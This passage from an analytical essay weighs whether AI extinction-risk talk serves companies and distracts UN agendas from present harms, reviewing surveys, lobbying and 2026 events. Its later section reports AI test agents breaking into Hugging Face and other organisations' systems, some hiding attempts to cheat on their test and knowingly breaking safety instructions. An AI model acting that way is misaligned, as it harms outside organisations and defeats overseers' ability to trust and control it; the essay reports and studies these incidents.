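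Luccioni and LaCroix go further, saying that the main proponents of catastrophic AI risk are executives, chief scientists and major investors. That claim is hard to defend as a description of the UN in 2026. The fourth briefer, Yoshua Bengio, is a scientist who does not run an AI company, and he told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The day before, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), world leaders had a new brief from the Scientific Panel that warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Lewis Brown, the ambassador of Liberia, which has no leading AI company to promote, said that "today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

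The idea is also older than the companies, though they may have amplified the fear. In 1965, half a century before OpenAI was founded, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that would design ever better machines.

The AI industry is also divided over existential risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers need, calls the fears overblown. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) distinguish people who fear extinction from "accelerationists", who want to unleash AI, and from critical scholars, who stress present harms. The claim that the framing serves companies' interests works best against executives who fear extinction. Applied to Huang, the argument would have to be that dismissing the fears serves Nvidia, which has an obvious reason to want people calm about AI and buying chips.

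### What do companies ask for in private?

A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches at the UN, because it risks little by supporting a rule that may never exist. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate "downstream" providers, the businesses that build products on another company's AI model, rather than the model's maker. A small firm selling a medical chatbot would then have to meet the obligations instead of the company that built the underlying model.

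This supports Gebru's suspicion that big companies try to pass on responsibility for their products. It fits poorly with the idea that they do so by spreading fear of extinction, because almost any rule to prevent extinction would have to apply to the makers of the most powerful models. In this case, the companies lobbied against the kind of rule that the framing would justify.

The same work describes two other tactics, neither of which depends on belief in a rogue superintelligence. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has praised the EU's data protection law as a template for AI rules, and some analysts suspect this is because large companies can afford to comply with it more easily than small ones. Technology companies also cite competition with China when they lobby in the United States.

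The critics fear what economists call "regulatory capture", in which an industry manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) says that giving firms like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google significant influence over AI policy can already count as capture. That conclusion seems premature, because an industry with influence has not necessarily got the rules it wants. To show capture, one would need to find a rule that protects the companies at the public's expense.

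Companies can also have influence at the UN without any talk of extinction. In July 2025, the organisers of AI for Good, a UN summit in Geneva, told Abeba Birhane to change her slides hours before her keynote. Birhane leads an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin. In *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), she said they objected to the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and other companies on a slide opposing the use of AI for war crimes, and to a slide about Meta's alleged use of pirated data. She removed the Meta slide and references to Gaza, but managed to keep the logos. This is her account, and it does not show that any company asked for the changes. If the organisers were protecting sponsors, they did so at an event devoted to AI's benefits, which would suggest that optimism about AI can serve the industry at least as well as fear of it.

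### Did the warnings of 2026 pay?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported the call. Share prices fell the following Monday, and *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) linked the fall to the prospect of weaker demand for chips and building materials. One might expect prices to rise if alarm were good marketing, so the fall is evidence against the marketing argument. It is only modest evidence, because a chip maker's share price is a poor guide to what investors think Anthropic is worth.

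President Donald Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and his own explanation was a "SICK conspiracy". The question is fair, but there are other possible answers. Executives might want rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. A slowdown would also be easier to accept for a company near the front than for one trying to catch up. Or executives might ask the UN for rules because they know that the United States can veto any binding decision by the Security Council.

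The last explanation is somewhat persuasive, but asking carried risks. Roytburg reports that Trump reminded AI companies of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" and singled out Amodei by name. The government had already held up the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. A company that only wanted attention could have found a less risky way to get it. Critics also tend to leave out the possibility that the executives believe what they say and also expect to profit from being the ones who build AI "safely".

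### Which rich countries?

The American government has attacked the existential-risk framing that supposedly serves rich countries in 2026. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled with approval that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

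By September, Trump was also dismissing the danger itself. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the United States must not lose an AI race with China. At the General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who fear AI with people who warn about climate change. Kratsios was more measured at the Security Council the next day. He said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance structures, and he wanted allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology".

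The American government seems to think that existential-risk framing threatens its interests. A story about opportunity, in which other countries use American technology, serves those interests. This puts critics in the Global South in an odd position, because their governments also want to talk about AI's benefits, though those governments hope to own more of the infrastructure.

China has not fully adopted the framing either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council about unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does. Before the Assembly opened, more than 20 leaders, mostly European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China backed the call.

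European governments might gain from such measures, since most of the companies that would have to slow down are in America or China. The events of 2026 would fit a claim that Europe is trying to restrain its competitors better than one about "rich countries" in general. The claim most relevant to the South came from Pakistan's foreign minister, who said that safety rules could keep latecomers from getting advanced AI at all. That would depend on the rule. Limits on training the most powerful models would affect the leading laboratories first, while limits on exporting chips or models would fall on countries that have neither.

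### Does gain explain why the framing is so prominent?

Rich countries and AI companies could benefit from the existential-risk framing even if it spread for other reasons. To test properly whether their interests explain its spread, we would need to know how much attention existential risk would have received if no company had stood to gain.

Events explain at least part of the rise in alarm in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face and the failures that Anthropic and Google disclosed were bad publicity for those companies, so it seems unlikely that the alarm was mainly marketing.

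*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that AI executives' prominence in policy debates probably comes from power and resources they already had. The list of Security Council briefers fits this, because people who ran AI companies were invited whatever they thought about extinction. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, for example, was invited even though he was wary of alarm. This supports the complaint about corporate influence but weakens the claim that the existential-risk framing produces it.

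Another possible explanation, which Singh and Vale borrow from the scholar Karin Kuhlemann, is that some risks are "sexy". A sudden disaster involving an intelligent machine is easy to picture, and the idea flatters the people who build such machines. Toxic waste and lost call-centre jobs are less dramatic. Journalists and diplomats could prefer the first kind of risk without anyone paying them to.

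AI companies have probably made the framing more prominent than it would otherwise be, since reporters quote their chief executives and governments invite them, but no one knows how much more.

### What a speaker's interest tells us

A warning about AI can be correct even if the people giving it profit from it, because the danger depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

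Motives affect how much we should learn from a warning. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. If an executive would warn about it 90% of the time when it is real and 60% when it isn't, because the warning is good for business either way, hearing the warning should raise your estimate to about 14%. If an independent scientist would warn 80% of the time when it is real and 10% when it isn't, the scientist's warning should raise it to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bengio's testimony should count for more than Altman's. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from Huang, who would lose sales if people feared AI, and from Delangue, whose platform depends on companies being free to share their models.

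Speakers' interests also deserve scrutiny because a meeting has time to discuss only a few dangers. Speakers can shape policy without saying anything false by choosing which true things are discussed, and executives may steer the discussion towards remedies they find acceptable. Altman partly conceded this when he told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm, Dunya News reports. Those questions would be worth asking even if every warning about extinction were sincere and correct.

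### Critics who think the danger is imaginary

Most of these arguments leave open whether AI could kill everyone, but Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis disputes it in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He thinks existential-risk claims distract from surveillance and the concentration of computing power, and let dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety. His main argument, though, is about the evidence. In the usual case for extinction, AI improves itself faster and faster, becomes superintelligent, and then pursues goals that are lethal to humans. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that, sixty years after I. J. Good proposed that machines could improve themselves in this way, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment, meaning a deadly mismatch between an AI's goals and ours.

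El Louadi's claim about autonomy has held up worst. He called the models of 2025 "narrow" and attributed their failures to ordinary statistical flaws. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Systems that can plan and carry out a break-in together are not narrow in any useful sense, whatever their statistical basis. He also wrote that standard techniques had made catastrophic failures far rarer each year, but the incidents of 2026 make that trend a poor reason for confidence.

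El Louadi's claim about self-improvement is partly out of date. He said that human researchers were behind every major advance in AI design and that progress showed no sign of accelerating itself. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and Amodei gave this as one of his reasons for slowing down. People still run the process, so El Louadi is right that nobody has shown an AI improving itself indefinitely without them. But the danger doesn't require that, because development could become dangerously fast with people still nominally in charge.

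Some of his evidence was weak even in 2025. He noted that research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in five years, while annual gains on a standard multiple-choice test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But gains on that test had to shrink, because a model that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves.

Neither lethal misalignment nor superintelligence has been observed, and El Louadi thinks sixty years without them should make us more sceptical. It should only to the extent that we would have expected to see them by now. A computer in 1985 could not have escaped human control, so the fact that none did is almost no evidence about the systems of 2026. And if lethal misalignment ever occurred on a global scale, nobody would survive to record it.

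Critics can object to the existential-risk framing without assuming that AI will stay weak. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. More capable AI strengthens that concern because those people can do more with it. This argument does not settle what happens if they lose control of the AI.

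## Does attention to extinction risk reduce attention to present harms?

The distraction claim could be true even if every warning about AI were sincere. A scientist with no financial stake in the industry can still take up committee time that might have gone to facial recognition. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from near-term dangers such as cyber attacks, but also that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

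Both warnings depend on the assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Researchers have since collected some evidence on this, but most of it concerns public opinion in rich countries and very little concerns the UN.

### The argument, step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, sets out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

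- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises.

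One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. If Sam Altman's job is a reason to discount his warnings, Uuk's job is also a reason to discount the paper somewhat, though most of its evidence is public and easy to check.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, which seems right. They also say extra investment could pay for work on present harms, but they give no example.

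They attribute the prominence of executives to existing power. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. In their examples from 2024, Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that restrictive staff agreements stopped employees from alerting regulators to safety problems. The OpenAI allegation suggests that the company would rather not discuss harm of any kind. Critics now have a better example from September 2026, when, according to Xinhua, Dario Amodei named misuse and loss of control to the Security Council as the two major risks. Those risks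 suit a meeting on international security, but neither is among the harms that the Southern coalitions put first.

On legislation, the paper cites California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These are good counterexamples to the idea that politicians always focus on the more distant danger, but they are all American and don't show what UN delegates would do.

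Swoboda and colleagues reply to the second premise that attention is not always zero-sum. Because extinction is such a large risk, people who think about it may also consider many smaller dangers that could lead to it. But they concede "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to clean biased and abusive text out of their training data, which someone worried about extinction might think is a waste of time.

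Their defence of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which did emphasise existential risk, is less convincing. They say that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. But the UN works mostly through international meetings, so if this reasoning is right, it leads to the outcome the objectors complain about, in which extinction is on the international agenda and discrimination is left to each government. That is little help to people whose own government uses AI to surveil them. Some present harms also cross borders, such as those from exported surveillance tools and outsourced data work.

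### Money and laws after the 2023 statement

Swoboda and colleagues take part of their evidence from a late-2023 analysis by someone in AI governance who leaned towards concern about existential risk. The analysis is now dated, but it was an early attempt to check the distraction claim against data.

The analysis found no sign that funders had abandoned present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that studies bias in AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though without a timetable.

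Google searches showed a similar pattern. Searches for well-known critics such as Timnit Gebru mostly held steady or rose after extinction risk made the news. Searches for "copyright" may have fallen slightly, but that term covers far more than AI.

The best evidence that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms was the Bletchley Park summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together.

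Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 figures cannot show a slow change in priorities. They also cannot show what the Algorithmic Justice League would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. None of the grants in the analysis went to a group in the Global South, where competition for money might work differently.

### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

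Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through an online research panel in three rounds between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

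One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. For "likelihood", they considered the next ten years, and for "impact", they rated how significant an outcome would be if it happened.

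The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for running many tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if all were false.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
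|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
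| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the changes in the last seven rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if reading about extinction reduced concern for present harms. Only one of the six passes the threshold. The seventh change, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, narrowly misses it. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. Based on the figures from Study 3, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

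Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, since extinction would be much worse than harms such as job loss. Perhaps many participants did not take the question literally, or rated present harms so high that the scale left little room to rate extinction higher.

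The experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make Americans and Britons care much less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because it measured only immediate reactions and the control group had probably already seen plenty of news about extinction risk by 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi's study also cannot show how institutions divide scarce resources, because it tested individual opinion and did not examine UN agendas, budgets or staff time. A participant who rates extinction an eight can still rate discrimination a nine, but a UN official who spends a day on a briefing about rogue AI has one less day for welfare algorithms. The study also had no participants from developing countries. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes words the finding more carefully than the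 paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### When people have to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. The survey, run in October 2025, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. The aim was to learn what would move people to act, for example by signing a petition.

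Of the six themes, jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low, even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit.

Some campaigners who want public pressure for rules against AI's dangers, including extinction, advise others with the same aim to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. If campaigners follow this advice, concern about present harms will help the campaign against extinction risk. This is roughly the reverse of the claim that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms.

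The test used only three messages per theme, a small sample of what could be said about each. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health average, and better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher. Still, the test suggests that extinction competes weakly for the American public's attention. Inequality, the theme closest to what Southern groups raise, also scored badly, and the test did not cover surveillance or data work. Campaigners against biometric cameras may lose more attention to worries about jobs and children than to extinction.

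### What summits leave out

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) are concerned that people who set agendas can have different priorities from the public. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT), they argue that prominent initiatives in rich countries, especially the Bletchley Park summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe, and that this drew attention away from harms researchers had already documented. They call the result a "visibility gap".

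To show what was missing, they reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of these models. They sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, societies or the natural world. A substantial share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. Others covered misinformation, unreliable performance or the extraction of labour and natural resources.

The review shows that anyone planning a summit in late 2023 could draw on plenty of research on present harms. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted only what researchers wrote about, not what the summit or the G7 discussed. They also did not test whether talk of extinction caused any omission. Governments might leave discrimination off an agenda because it embarrasses them, or because they want the companies to attend.

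The review covers only English-language work published up to 2023, so it would also leave out harms described only in Portuguese or Swahili. Many of the papers it covers had not been peer reviewed.

These findings are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because voters may keep worrying about bias even while ministers spend three out of four roundtables on other topics. Their experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that attention to extinction risk distracts the public from present harms, but it leaves open whether such attention displaces those harms from international agendas.

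### Losing share while gaining mentions

Arguments about UN agendas can go wrong because "less attention" can mean either fewer mentions or a smaller share of the discussion. Suppose a researcher divides the General Assembly's annual debate into 10,000 passages and labels those about AI. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages on present harms | 30 | 120 |
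| Passages on extinction or loss of control | 10 | 180 |
| All passages on AI | 40 | 300 |
| Present harms as a share of AI passages | 75% | 40% |
| Present harms as a share of the whole debate | 0.3% | 1.2% |

A critic could truthfully say that present harms had fallen from three quarters of the discussion of AI to two fifths, and a defender that speakers mentioned them four times as often. Neither figure shows whether talk of extinction distracted from present harms, because that depends on what speakers would have said in Year 2 if nobody had raised extinction. If they would have mentioned present harms 200 times, talk of extinction reduced the number of mentions by 80, but if they would have done so only 60 times, because most delegations would have ignored AI, it doubled the number.

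A smaller share of the discussion for present harms can be harmless in the General Assembly's general debate, where AI can take time from other subjects and present harms and extinction risk can both get more time. In a meeting devoted to AI, such as the Global Dialogue, a smaller share is a real loss because there are no other subjects to take time from. If such a meeting has twelve hours in both years, and time is divided as in the table, the time for present harms falls from nine hours to just under five.

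Count and share can also grow at different rates in real data. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the number of company annual reports mentioning AI as a risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 28 to 643. Their share rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%, because the collection of reports also grew.

*What Does AI Success Look Like* (2026) offers a better clue about the UN than the number of delegations raising AI. It used software to find clusters of related words in documents from bodies such as the UN, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. Outside the European Union's documents, the most common topics included human rights, sustainable development, computing infrastructure, and diversity and inclusion. Extinction is not on its list of the most common topics.

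This counts against a strong form of the distraction claim, that talk of extinction has taken over the UN's texts. But adopted texts are negotiated and cautiously worded, and governments may fill them with references to human rights while their ministers talk about something else. Texts can also mention a topic often without leading to action on it.

### A study that could settle it for the UN

Researchers already have most of the tools to test this question properly. UN Geneva (2023) reports that UN staff used AI to analyse the speeches of 178 leaders and ministers after the 2023 general debate, and found that climate, development and peace were the top concerns. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) drew 4,525 passages on climate change from 1,987 speeches in the same annual debate and used a language model to classify whether each was about climate security, a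 method that would also work for passages on AI.

A study of the distraction claim would need speeches and resolutions from several years before 2023 to at least 2027. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) found that some subjects of UN resolutions persist for years, while others appear after a crisis and fade. Data from only the months after the summer of 2026 would not show whether loss of control is a lasting subject or a passing one.

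The researchers would label each passage for existential risk, catastrophic risk, specific present harms, and access to AI. Access needs its own label because it may draw more attention away from present harms than extinction risk does. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 6 of UNGA80*, on the 2025 debate, found that speakers stressed AI's potential benefits for health, education and productivity in the poorest countries, as well as its risks. If ministers use their speaking time on AI to ask for data centres, talk of extinction is not the reason they leave out discrimination.

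Some passages would need several labels. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that António Guterres talked about concentrated power, disrupted labour markets, global security and missing oversight when he opened the general debate in September 2026. A coder who had to choose one label would be giving one of these concerns a priority that Guterres had not. Yoshua Bengio's three threats raise the same problem, because one of them, concentration of power, is also a complaint of the Southern coalitions.

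People would have to check a sample of the labels by hand, and they would need to check the raw text too. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of a General Assembly session on the Scientific Panel, repeats "I'm sorry" and "It's okay" until the Assembly's president starts speaking after 23 minutes. A program that counted words would count these phrases as debate.

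Speeches take little effort, so the study should also track spending and staffing. It could measure the number of posts in the UN human rights office that deal with AI, the cost of supporting the Scientific Panel, and the travel funds for people from developing countries. Some of this is in published budgets. For staff time, the researchers would probably have to ask officials to keep diaries or share their calendars.

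The hardest part would be separating the effect of extinction talk from the general growth of interest in AI. Researchers could use the Security Council meeting of September 2026, where Bengio and the company heads gave their warnings. They could compare how much the Council's fifteen members said about present harms before and after the meeting with how much similar countries outside the Council said. If members then said less about surveillance and discrimination than the comparison countries did, that would be the first good evidence from the UN for the distraction claim. If they said more, that would support the view that attention to one danger spreads to others.

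Because there are only fifteen members, such a comparison would detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one. Diplomats from other countries would also have heard the warnings through the news. Following the same delegations and offices over many years would help show whether a country that starts talking about extinction then spends less time on present harms than its earlier speeches would lead us to expect.

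### Is loss of control still "speculative"?

Critics often contrast "speculative" risks with "real" harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues drew this contrast in 2024, calling the research behind the extinction statement "scant and broadly disputed". "Speculative" can mean that something has never happened, or that there is little reason to expect it. The events of 2026 changed whether some of the dangers critics had in mind count as speculative.

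The most serious incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The UN's Scientific Panel made it the subject of its first thematic brief, in September. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some concealed their attempts to cheat on the test. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

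In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), the Panel said the immediate lesson of the break-in was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Overlooking cybersecurity is an ordinary failure of product safety, but better cybersecurity would not be enough to address the graver concern, because future agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

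Outside experts also disagreed. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the system had not gone rogue but had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malice. Both descriptions fit an event that actually happened.

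Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company announced a fourth case in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed that case, and a wider search of 481 million found no others. Anthropic says it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a mistake had connected them to the real internet. That makes their behaviour less alarming than a deliberate attack on a target they knew to be real, but they still broke into the systems of real organisations.

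AI agents have acted against their developers' intentions and harmed outsiders, so critics can no longer describe loss of control as purely hypothetical. Human extinction is still speculative in the sense that it has not happened, and these incidents do not show how likely it is. An agent that steals the answers to a test is far less capable than one that could defeat every attempt to stop it.

The contrast between speculative and real also makes some claims about present harms seem better supported than they are. Wrongful denials of food in Telangana are well documented, but no one has yet measured the South's share of AI's environmental damage. Calling both "real" and every failure of control "speculative" hides differences in the evidence.

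Critics have a stronger case when they compare the harm done so far. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The mistakes in Telangana probably left thousands of people without their food rations. If the UN allocated its time according to the number of people already harmed, welfare software would come well ahead of escaped agents. The case for putting loss of control first depends on what more capable systems might do and how little warning there might be.

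The incidents have already moved some attention at the UN. The Scientific Panel chose AI agents over surveillance or data work for its first thematic brief, and released an unedited version in time for world leaders' arrival in New York. A recent break-in explains that choice at least as well as years of talk about extinction. The Panel had also covered present harms in July, when it warned in its first report that AI could reinforce global inequalities, according to UN India's *AI explained*. The subjects of its next few briefs will be better evidence, and the distraction claim will look stronger if they keep covering agents and not surveillance.

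## Do present harms and catastrophic risks have common causes?

According to the distraction claim, present harms and catastrophes compete for the same attention. Some researchers reply that the two are largely one problem, so work on either can help with the other. They make two separate arguments for this, which people often treat as one.

One argument is that present harms help to bring about catastrophes, so reducing those harms would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The other is that both have the same cause. In that case, remedying present harms alone could leave the catastrophic risk in place, whereas addressing the cause would help to prevent both.

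### How a present harm could lead to a catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, made the first argument a few months before ChatGPT came out. They argued that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without first becoming as capable as a person. Bucknall was an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and Dori-Hacohen's laboratory studies threats to reliable information, so the paper brought together two fields whose researchers rarely talked to each other.

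They borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being the catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. The war might not end humanity, but it could push governments into building or using weapons that would.

One of their paths starts with surveillance. They cite Steven Feldstein, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had realised, in democracies as well as closed autocracies. Laws have not kept up, and even democracies with strong courts often fail to protect rights in their own surveillance programmes. A government that can identify everyone at a protest can arrest the organisers before the next one. If opponents can never organise, the regime may become impossible to remove. If such a regime became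 worldwide and permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe.

The evidence for the early steps is good. Activists in 84 states have told the UN how surveillance made them censor themselves or stay away from protests. The case for the last steps is much weaker, because a permanent worldwide regime would need one state to dominate all the others, or many repressive states to stop threatening one another. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that surveillance makes such a regime possible, however unlikely.

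A second path runs through social media to a pandemic:

1. Social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they train recommendation software to keep people on the site.
2. Angry and emotional posts hold people's attention, so the software shows more of them.
3. Users become more polarised, and false claims spread more easily.
4. When a deadly virus appears, fewer people trust the authorities enough to quarantine, wear a mask or accept a vaccine.
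5. The virus kills far more people than it would have otherwise.

Researchers have documented the first two steps well, and the Covid pandemic showed that false claims about vaccines can spread widely on social media during an outbreak. The third step is less certain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that software built for engagement amplifies polarising content, but that scientists still poorly understand how individual encounters with AI add up to effects on a whole society. The path also needs a virus much deadlier than Covid, which misinformation does not create.

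Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram with arrows linking AI's effects to six sources of existential risk, and used it to rank the effects tentatively. Rivalry between states, which could lead to an arms race or a nuclear war, affected five of the six sources. Surveillance, which rights groups put near the top of their lists of harms, came near the bottom of this ranking. It affected only one source, so they judged it to be of less concern. They call these conclusions highly uncertain because counting arrows doesn't measure how strong each link is.

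### One blow or many

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the usual version, a superintelligent AI acts suddenly, and humanity either dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, build up until they pass a critical threshold. By then society has lost so much resilience that a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse.

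An invented example shows how present harms could raise catastrophic risk. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 8, and larger shocks come once a century on average. Years of fraud, cyberattacks and distrust then lower its limit to 5, though no single fraud or cyberattack would have seemed existential. Shocks larger than 5 come once a decade on average, so the society is now about ten times as likely to collapse in any given year, even though shocks have become no more frequent.

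In their risk-factor account, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen start with familiar catastrophes, such as nuclear war, and ask how AI could make them more likely or worse. On the accumulative view, by contrast, the accumulated harms make up most of the catastrophe, and the final shock can be fairly ordinary.

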